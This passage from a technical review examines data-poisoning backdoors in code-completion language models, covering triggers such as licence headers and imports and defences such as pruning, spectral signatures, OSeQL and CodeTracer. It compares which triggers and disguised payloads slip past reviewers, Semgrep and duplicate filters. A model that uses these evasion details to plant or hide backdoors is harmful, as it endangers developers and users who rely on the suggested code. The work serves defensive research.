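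Schuster and colleagues disabled far more of the model, 80% of the hidden units in GPT-2's last layer. After their targeted data-poisoning attacks on GPT-2, ECB was the top suggestion in 49.5% of cases and SSLv3 in 46.3%. The repair reduced both rates to zero. It also lowered the model's general accuracy by about 2 percentage points, a larger loss than most of the attacks had caused. Rubel and colleagues saw no such loss, probably because they pruned less and retrained on more data.

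The repair worked less well on Pythia. SSLv3 was still the top suggestion in 33.3% of cases in the targeted projects, down from 96.7%. The backdoor also remained selective, since the rate in other projects was only 1.3%. General accuracy fell by about 7 points.

All three groups assumed that the defender has clean data. A company with a lot of clean data could have trained on it from the start, although a small set for repairs may be easier to vet than a whole training corpus. For rare calls, the defender could add hand-checked examples of secure code, but would have to guess which calls an attacker chose.

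### What a sound robustness test would vary

A sound test would start with the four-way comparison used earlier to tell a backdoor from a followed instruction, then change one condition at a time and report the payload rate with and without the trigger at each step. Without both rates, a repair that makes the payload rarer everywhere would look the same as one that breaks its link to the trigger.

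| Condition | Aghakhani and colleagues | Rubel and colleagues | Schuster and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt without the trigger | No | Yes | No, other files instead |
| Unpoisoned model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Changed wording | No | One word | New import lines, checked by hand |
| Changed position | No | Random, not reported by distance | Random, not reported by distance |
| Temperature | Best of three | One setting | Not relevant to the ranking |
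| Model size | Two sizes | Three sizes | One size for each system |
| More passes on poisoned data | Yes | No | No |
| Clean retraining | With pruning | With pruning | With pruning |

None of the three studies meets the whole standard. Rubel and colleagues come closest, because they measured the trigger's effect separately from the payload's general frequency, both across model sizes and after the repair. They tested only licence and copyright text, so comment phrases, docstring wording and imports lack an equally careful study. Researchers could run the easiest missing experiments without new training, by giving an existing poisoned model the same prompts with a paraphrased comment, sorted imports or the top of the file cut off.

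## How noticeable triggers are to reviewers and filters

A person or program could notice a backdoor in the training files, the developer's own file or the model's suggestion. The suggestion normally contains the payload but not the trigger.

Most security tools look for insecure code, so they can detect the payload without identifying the trigger. Rubel and colleagues ran the static analysis tool Semgrep on about 2,800 poisoned files for each of seven payloads. With the payload in plain form, Semgrep flagged more than 2,300 files for six of the seven. With one word of the payload replaced, it flagged no files for five of the seven. For the other two, it flagged 80 files each, all copies of a single original that already contained a match. The trigger text was in the files in both tests and did not affect the results.

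### Where each kind of trigger looks out of place

A trigger that was in the victim's file before the attack can't look odd there, because the developers added it themselves. It looks out of place in the training data, where the attacker has to put the same text in files that contain the payload, usually files taken from other projects.

How odd a trigger looks depends on how common its text is. The table is based on the header frequencies that Rubel and colleagues measured and a hypothetical training set of 80,000 files to which an attacker adds 160.

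| Header | Ordinary files that contain it | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Notice beginning "Copyright (c)" | About 7,200 | 2% more |
| Apache licence | About 6,600 | 2% more |
| One-line GPL notice | About 104 | 2.5 times as many |
| Sugar Tensor author line | None, unless the project is in the data | 160 |

The text that best singles out a victim is therefore the easiest to find in the training data, for anyone who knows to search for it. As a defence, Schuster and colleagues suggest extracting a project's distinctive text the way an attacker would, then searching the training data for other files that contain it. They expect the search to work but did not test it. A defender would have to repeat the search for every project or company that needs protection, and the model's maker doesn't know them all. A company that wants to search for its own header needs access to the training data.

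The other kinds of trigger differ in the same two places.

| Trigger | In the training files | In the developer's file |
|---|---|---|
| Invented comment | One sentence repeated word for word in many files | Missing unless someone adds it, and then it may read as an ordinary description |
| Function docstring | The same wording on functions from different projects | Ordinary if it describes the function |
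| Library import | Ordinary, because the code needs it | Ordinary |
| Project import | A module that the surrounding project doesn't contain | Ordinary |
| Unrelated import | An import that nothing in the file uses | The same, and many code checkers report it |
| File path | Ordinary, and not part of the file's text | Not in the text at all |

A library import is the hardest trigger to notice, since it looks normal in both the training data and a developer's own code. A program could detect a project import in the training data by checking whether each imported module exists in the same repository or in a public package index. Nobody appears to have tested such a check on poisoned data. It would also flag many harmless files, because people often publish fragments of larger projects.

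Attackers also leave signs because they need many examples. Schuster and colleagues estimate that their data-poisoning attack adds at least 800 files with about 180,000 lines of code. Only 1.5% of repositories are that large, but they supply about 42% of the code in the training data, so a model's maker can't simply drop them. The files for the GPT-2 attack also repeat identifying text, which a simple count would reveal.

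### What people notice

Most of the human evidence concerns the payload. Yan and colleagues watched ten programmers use a poisoned completion model in Visual Studio Code. They averaged 5.7 years of programming experience, and six had a background in security. Their first task was to build a small Flask page that fetches and displays product categories from a web service. The model suggested code that turned off the certificate check and did not escape the template. The participants then wrote a simple chat server with help from a clean model. They could look things up online but not ask another language model, and the researchers had not told them that the study was about insecure suggestions.

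Nine of the ten participants accepted at least one of the two payloads unchanged. The tenth, who had a security background, edited the code because they were unsure it worked, but left the payloads in. The researchers found no significant difference between the acceptance rates for the poisoned model (eight of ten) and the clean one (seven of ten).

That comparison is weak. With ten people and the researchers' threshold, the test would have detected greater caution towards the poisoned model only if two or fewer participants had accepted its code. Participants also used the two models for different tasks, always in the same order. The study does support the simpler conclusion that programmers who want working code often accept an insecure suggestion without examining it. It did not test whether they would notice a trigger, since nobody asked them to look for one.

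In *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), three participants searched for poisoned examples in code meant for models that summarise functions or predict their names. Some examples contained a fixed piece of dead code, some contained dead code that varied from file to file, and some had small name changes adapted to each program. The participants found all the examples with dead code and almost none with adapted names.

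Their methods explain the result. One participant who found a suspicious snippet used the editor's search function to find the others. This didn't work for the dead code, which varied, so he had to find it by rereading. Another participant labelled messy code as poisoned. A reviewer could also search for a comment trigger repeated word for word, but would first have to find it suspicious. A sentence about processing a template gives little reason for suspicion, and a licence notice gives even less.

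*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) describes a similar exercise, in which annotators marked code as clean or poisoned. One of its examples has a loop that can never run and a log message ending in random letters. In another, the trigger seems to be part of the variable name `expired_ite`, which could pass for a typo. *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024) excludes inserted statements because people and static analysis tools can easily detect them.

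All of these triggers are in program code. None of the studies asked people to find a comment, docstring, licence notice or import, so the claim that reviewers miss such triggers has been argued but not tested. Researchers could test it without much difficulty by giving reviewers training files, some with another company's header, and counting how many they question.

### Similarity checks and near-duplicates

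In a test by Schuster and colleagues, poisoned files aimed at a project resembled that project's code no more than random files did. They took five sets of poisoned files from their attacks on Pythia and compared each with the targeted project's files using MOSS, a program that teachers use to detect copied homework. MOSS matched 42 lines on average, and 46 when they replaced the poisoned files with an equal number of random files from the training data.

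MOSS failed because it measures how much code two files share. The identifying text in each poisoned file is only a name or at most five lines, and the rest of the file comes from elsewhere. Schuster and colleagues expect a search for the few distinctive lines to do better because it would ignore the rest of the file. The test covered only names and passages of code because Pythia's input excludes comments.

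Comparing files with each other is a more promising way to find the poisoned ones, because most of these attacks use many near-identical copies of a few originals. A developer who removes near-duplicates from the training data, as many already do, would delete most of the poisoned files whatever the trigger was.

But some attacks work without duplicates. Rubel and colleagues repeated their attacks with the relevant functions inserted into varied files. The payload still appeared in 46% to 64% of suggestions for unsafe file sending, ECB mode and the low iteration count, but the attacks on YAML loading and certificate checks became much weaker. The researchers suspect that the unnatural mix of functions in these files, rather than the missing duplicates, may explain the weaker results.

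### Outliers in the model's internal numbers

Some filters use a model's hidden states, the long lists of numbers it computes as it processes a file and from which it predicts the next token. If poisoned files share a feature that clean files lack, their hidden states may also differ from those of clean files.

Activation clustering reduces each file's hidden state to about ten numbers, divides the files into two groups and labels one group as poisoned. The spectral signature method looks for the direction in which the hidden states vary most. Let $h_i$ be the hidden state for file $i$, $\bar h$ the average over all files, and $v$ the direction of greatest variation. Each file gets the score

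$$s_i=\big((h_i-\bar h)\cdot v\big)^2$$

and the defender discards the files with the highest scores.

*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) reports good results with this approach for dead-code triggers, where clean and poisoned files formed two well-separated groups. Schuster and colleagues had much less success, even though they gave the filters examples of the attacker's own files. The table shows their results for targeted data poisoning.

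| System and payload | Activation clustering: clean flagged / poisoned caught | Spectral signatures: clean flagged / poisoned caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB mode | 41.2% / 92.3% | 89.8% / 82.7% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 42.9% / 73.0% | 57.2% / 57.0% |
| Pythia, ECB mode | 54.9% / 100% | 50.1% / 42.3% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 44.5% / 99.7% | 17.8% / 100% |

In three of the four cases, spectral signatures flagged clean files at least as often as poisoned ones, so they were no better than random choice. Even with the best result, a filter that catches all 160 poisoned files among 80,000 and flags 17.8% of the clean ones would discard about 14,200 clean files, or 89 for every poisoned one.

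Yan and colleagues got similar results with their template comment. They tested 20 poisoned files and 20 of the secure files they had added alongside them. Activation clustering flagged 85% of each group, while spectral signatures flagged 80% of the secure files and 70% of the poisoned ones. The test was hard because the two groups differed only in the trigger and the payload.

Rubel and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about spectral signatures. Discarding about 3% of the training data removed 80% of the poisoned files in each of their nine licence and copyright attacks. Between 62% and 82% of the discarded files were poisoned. Only the prompt-indexing attack was hard to filter out, since removing 80% of its poisoned files meant discarding 67% of the data.

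The results differ partly because the studies set the cut-off differently. A defender who discards 3% of a training set can lose no more than about 3% of the clean files, however poor the filter is. Schuster and colleagues used a fixed threshold on the score, which doesn't limit how many clean files are discarded. But discarding 3% at random would catch only 3% of the poisoned files, so the 80% reflects a real difference between poisoned and clean files.

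How the researchers built the poisoned files probably explains much of the rest. Rubel and colleagues made thousands of files from 40 originals that all dealt with the same task, so the files would have similar hidden states even without a trigger. Schuster and colleagues used each original at most three times. The prompt-indexing files fit this explanation, because they came from 120 originals with no common task. The studies also used different models and hidden states, since Rubel and colleagues averaged over every token in the file. Running the spectral filter on their varied files would show how much its performance depends on the duplicates.

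The share of poisoned files matters too. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the files is poisoned and their average hidden state lies a distance $\Delta$ from that of the clean files, this gap adds

$$\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta^2$$

to the variation in that direction. At 2%, the rate in the Rubel experiments, the factor before $\Delta^2$ is 0.0196. At 0.2%, the rate in the CodeBreaker experiments, it is 0.0020, about a tenth as large. The direction of greatest variation is then more likely to reflect something harmless, such as the difference between test files and web applications.

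Removing 80% of the poisoned files may not stop an attack. If 2% of the data were poisoned at the start, about 0.4% would still be poisoned afterward, and the copyright line worked as a trigger at 0.2%. Catching every poisoned file would have required discarding about 4% of the data in the easiest case and 85% in another.

In 2026 Gao and colleagues tested two related methods, K-means and spectral clustering, on eight attacks with the template payload and very few poisoned files. K-means missed 67% to 91% of the poisoned files, and spectral clustering missed 55% to 91%. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) studies the spectral signature method in more detail, but its triggers are dead code and renamed identifiers. It also warns that developers may prefer a poisoned model if their test data is poisoned too, because it then scores higher.

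### Deleting one line at a time

A defender who has a suspicious file can look for the trigger directly. Hussain, Rabin and colleagues (2023), in *Occlusion-based Detection of Trojan-triggering Inputs in Large Language Models of Code*, present a method called OSeQL for models that classify code, for example as safe or vulnerable. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the whole file and record its answer and its confidence.
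2. Delete one line, run the model again and restore the line. Do this for every line.
3. Look for a deletion that changes the confidence far more than the others do.
4. Keep it only if it also reverses the model's answer. If several remain, choose the one with the largest effect.
5. Ask a person to check the line.

To decide what counts as far more, one version of OSeQL uses a standard rule for outliers. It sorts the confidence values and finds $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, the values one quarter and three quarters of the way up the list. It then flags anything outside the range

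$$\big[\,Q_1-1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1),\;\; Q_3+1.5\,(Q_3-Q_1)\,\big]$$

One test file contains a C function that fails to check whether a memory allocation succeeded. The researchers added the line `int capacity = 5333;`, which does nothing, and their poisoned model classified the function as safe. Deleting that line produced the only outlier, and the model then correctly classified the function as vulnerable.

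OSeQL found the exact trigger line in about 98% of triggered files, but it also reported a trigger in 55% of clean files in the vulnerability task and 75% in a task about duplicate code. In the vulnerability task, 39% of the false alarms pointed to a single curly brace, whose removal breaks the syntax. If one file in 10,000 contained a trigger, a 55% false alarm rate would produce about 5,500 false alarms for each real trigger. The method is therefore better suited to checking files that someone already suspects. It took 3.5 seconds for an average file of 55 lines, which is too slow to run before every suggestion.

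Hussain and colleagues tested only one-line dead-code triggers, and only on classifiers. Completion is harder to check this way because the model has no fixed set of answers. A defender could record the probability of the original suggestion and measure how much it falls when each line is deleted. But deleting many harmless lines would also lower it, since the suggestion should change when the model loses a comment that describes the task or an import that the suggested call depends on.

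Yan and colleagues tried the idea on a completion model, using a longer trigger of four lines of text from one of Meta's repositories. They deleted the third line and compared the results at three temperatures.

| Temperature | Insecure suggestions with all four lines | With the third line missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 88 of 400 | 70 of 400 |
| 0.6 | 82 of 400 | 60 of 400 |
| 1.0 | 88 of 400 | 57 of 400 |

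The backdoor mostly survived, so a search for one decisive line would probably miss it. A defender would need roughly 750 suggestions with the line and 750 without it to reliably detect the difference between the middle pair of rates, 20.5% and 15%, in a single file. The defender would have to repeat this for every line.

Deleting whole blocks should work better for licence notices. A file has only a few blocks, such as the header, the imports and each docstring, so the defender would need far fewer tests. A file path needs a separate test because it isn't a line in the file.

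### Looking for unnatural text

Another group of methods needs neither the poisoned model nor an example of the attack. They use a separate language model to find text that doesn't fit its surroundings. The usual measure is perplexity, calculated as

$$\text{PPL}(x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Big)$$

Hussain and colleagues describe ONION, a method for ordinary prose that deletes one word at a time. If perplexity drops sharply, the deleted word was out of place and may be a trigger. KillBadCode (2025) applies the same idea to code. It deletes tokens from the training files and adds up each token's effect across all of them, because removing a harmless token can also make a single file look more natural. It then discards the files that contain the most suspicious tokens. It targets triggers in program code, such as changed names and dead statements.

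This approach should work well against the comments in *AKRASIA*, which consist of rare, unrelated words, but poorly against a comment like "Bind the server to interface" placed above code that does that. A licence notice would be even harder to detect. Common notices appear thousands of times in training data, so language models can predict them almost perfectly, and deleting one would make the rest of the file look less natural.

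In attacks that hide part of the payload, however, the notice contains a random word, such as `license.tab` instead of `license.txt`. The changed word is hard to predict and would stand out in a single file. But the attacker uses a different word in each file, so a method that adds up each word's effect across the training set would not find a large total for any of them. A defender could instead add up the effects by position, looking for licence notices that differ from the standard text in one place.

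An import that the rest of the file uses would look natural, and a method that reads only file contents would miss a trigger in the file path. These are predictions based on how the method works, because the triggers it was built for do not include ordinary comments, headers or imports.

### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

The methods above try to find the poison before anyone knows what the payload is. CodeTracer, by Gao and colleagues, starts after a user has reported an insecure suggestion. The service provider gives the prompt and the suggestion to a language model, which writes a structured description of the insecure behaviour, including other forms the code could take. A search program then compares the insecure code with every function in the training data and keeps the 500 most similar files. The language model then checks each of these files for the same behaviour.

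In the main tests, CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. After the researchers removed the files it found and retrained the model, the attack success rate was 3% or lower. Tracing one suggestion took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33. CodeTracer missed at most 5% of the poisoned files when the attacker knew how it worked and tried to defeat it.

It also flagged between 25 and 72 of the 80,000 clean files. That is less than 0.1%, but most attacks had only 20 poisoned files, so most of the flagged files were clean. Some of the false alarms in the certificate task may be clean files that really do turn off the check. This can't explain the false alarms in the template task, because 80,000 ordinary files would contain only about two examples of that payload. For either task, a person could read all the flagged files in an afternoon.

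CodeTracer works equally well with different triggers because it compares payloads. Gao and colleagues tested a comment, an unrelated import and a library import, and CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files with each. They did not test licence notices or file paths, but neither should make much difference to the search.

The method can also reveal the trigger indirectly, because once the provider has the poisoned files, it can look for text that they share and that similar clean files lack. If they all carry one company's header, that header is probably the trigger and the company is probably the target. A path trigger would also show up if the provider kept the file paths.

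The process is weak because it depends on a report to start it. In the user study by Yan and colleagues, none of the ten participants removed the payloads, and a suggestion that nobody questions will never be reported to the provider. A static analysis tool could file reports automatically, but it would miss payloads that the attacker has disguised to evade it. An attacker could also send false reports, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check reports first.

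### Recovering an unknown trigger from the model

A defender who has only the finished model can try to work backwards to the trigger, for example by adapting the search that Chen and colleagues used to find natural backdoors. The defender would choose a suspected payload, such as ECB mode, and look for text that makes that payload most likely across many prompts. The defender has to guess the payload first because a completion model can produce any code, whereas a classifier has a fixed set of answers to try in turn. Yan and colleagues mention PICCOLO, which looks for a phrase that makes a model misjudge a sentence's sentiment, but say it isn't clear how to adapt such methods to models that generate text.

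Even a successful search doesn't prove that someone planted a backdoor, since Chen and colleagues found working triggers in unpoisoned models. The problem is worse for code completion, because the INSEC attack, described earlier, uses this kind of search to find comments that make clean models write insecure code much more often. A defender who finds such a comment therefore also has to test it on a clean version of the model.

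A trigger's length also affects whether a search can find it. Chen and colleagues searched for short names. A full licence notice has hundreds of tokens, so a search would be unlikely to reconstruct all of it, but might find a fragment that is enough to activate the backdoor. A search that only adds text to the file would miss a trigger in the file path.

A company doesn't need to search for naturally present triggers, because it already has the text that an attacker would use. It can add each of its own headers, internal module names and directory names to a set of ordinary prompts, and compare the suggestions with those from the unmodified prompts. A static analysis tool can count the insecure suggestions, so the company doesn't need to guess the payload, although the tool would miss a disguised payload. An effect as large as the one Rubel and colleagues measured for the Apache licence,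 from 5% to 66%, would be obvious with a few dozen prompts.
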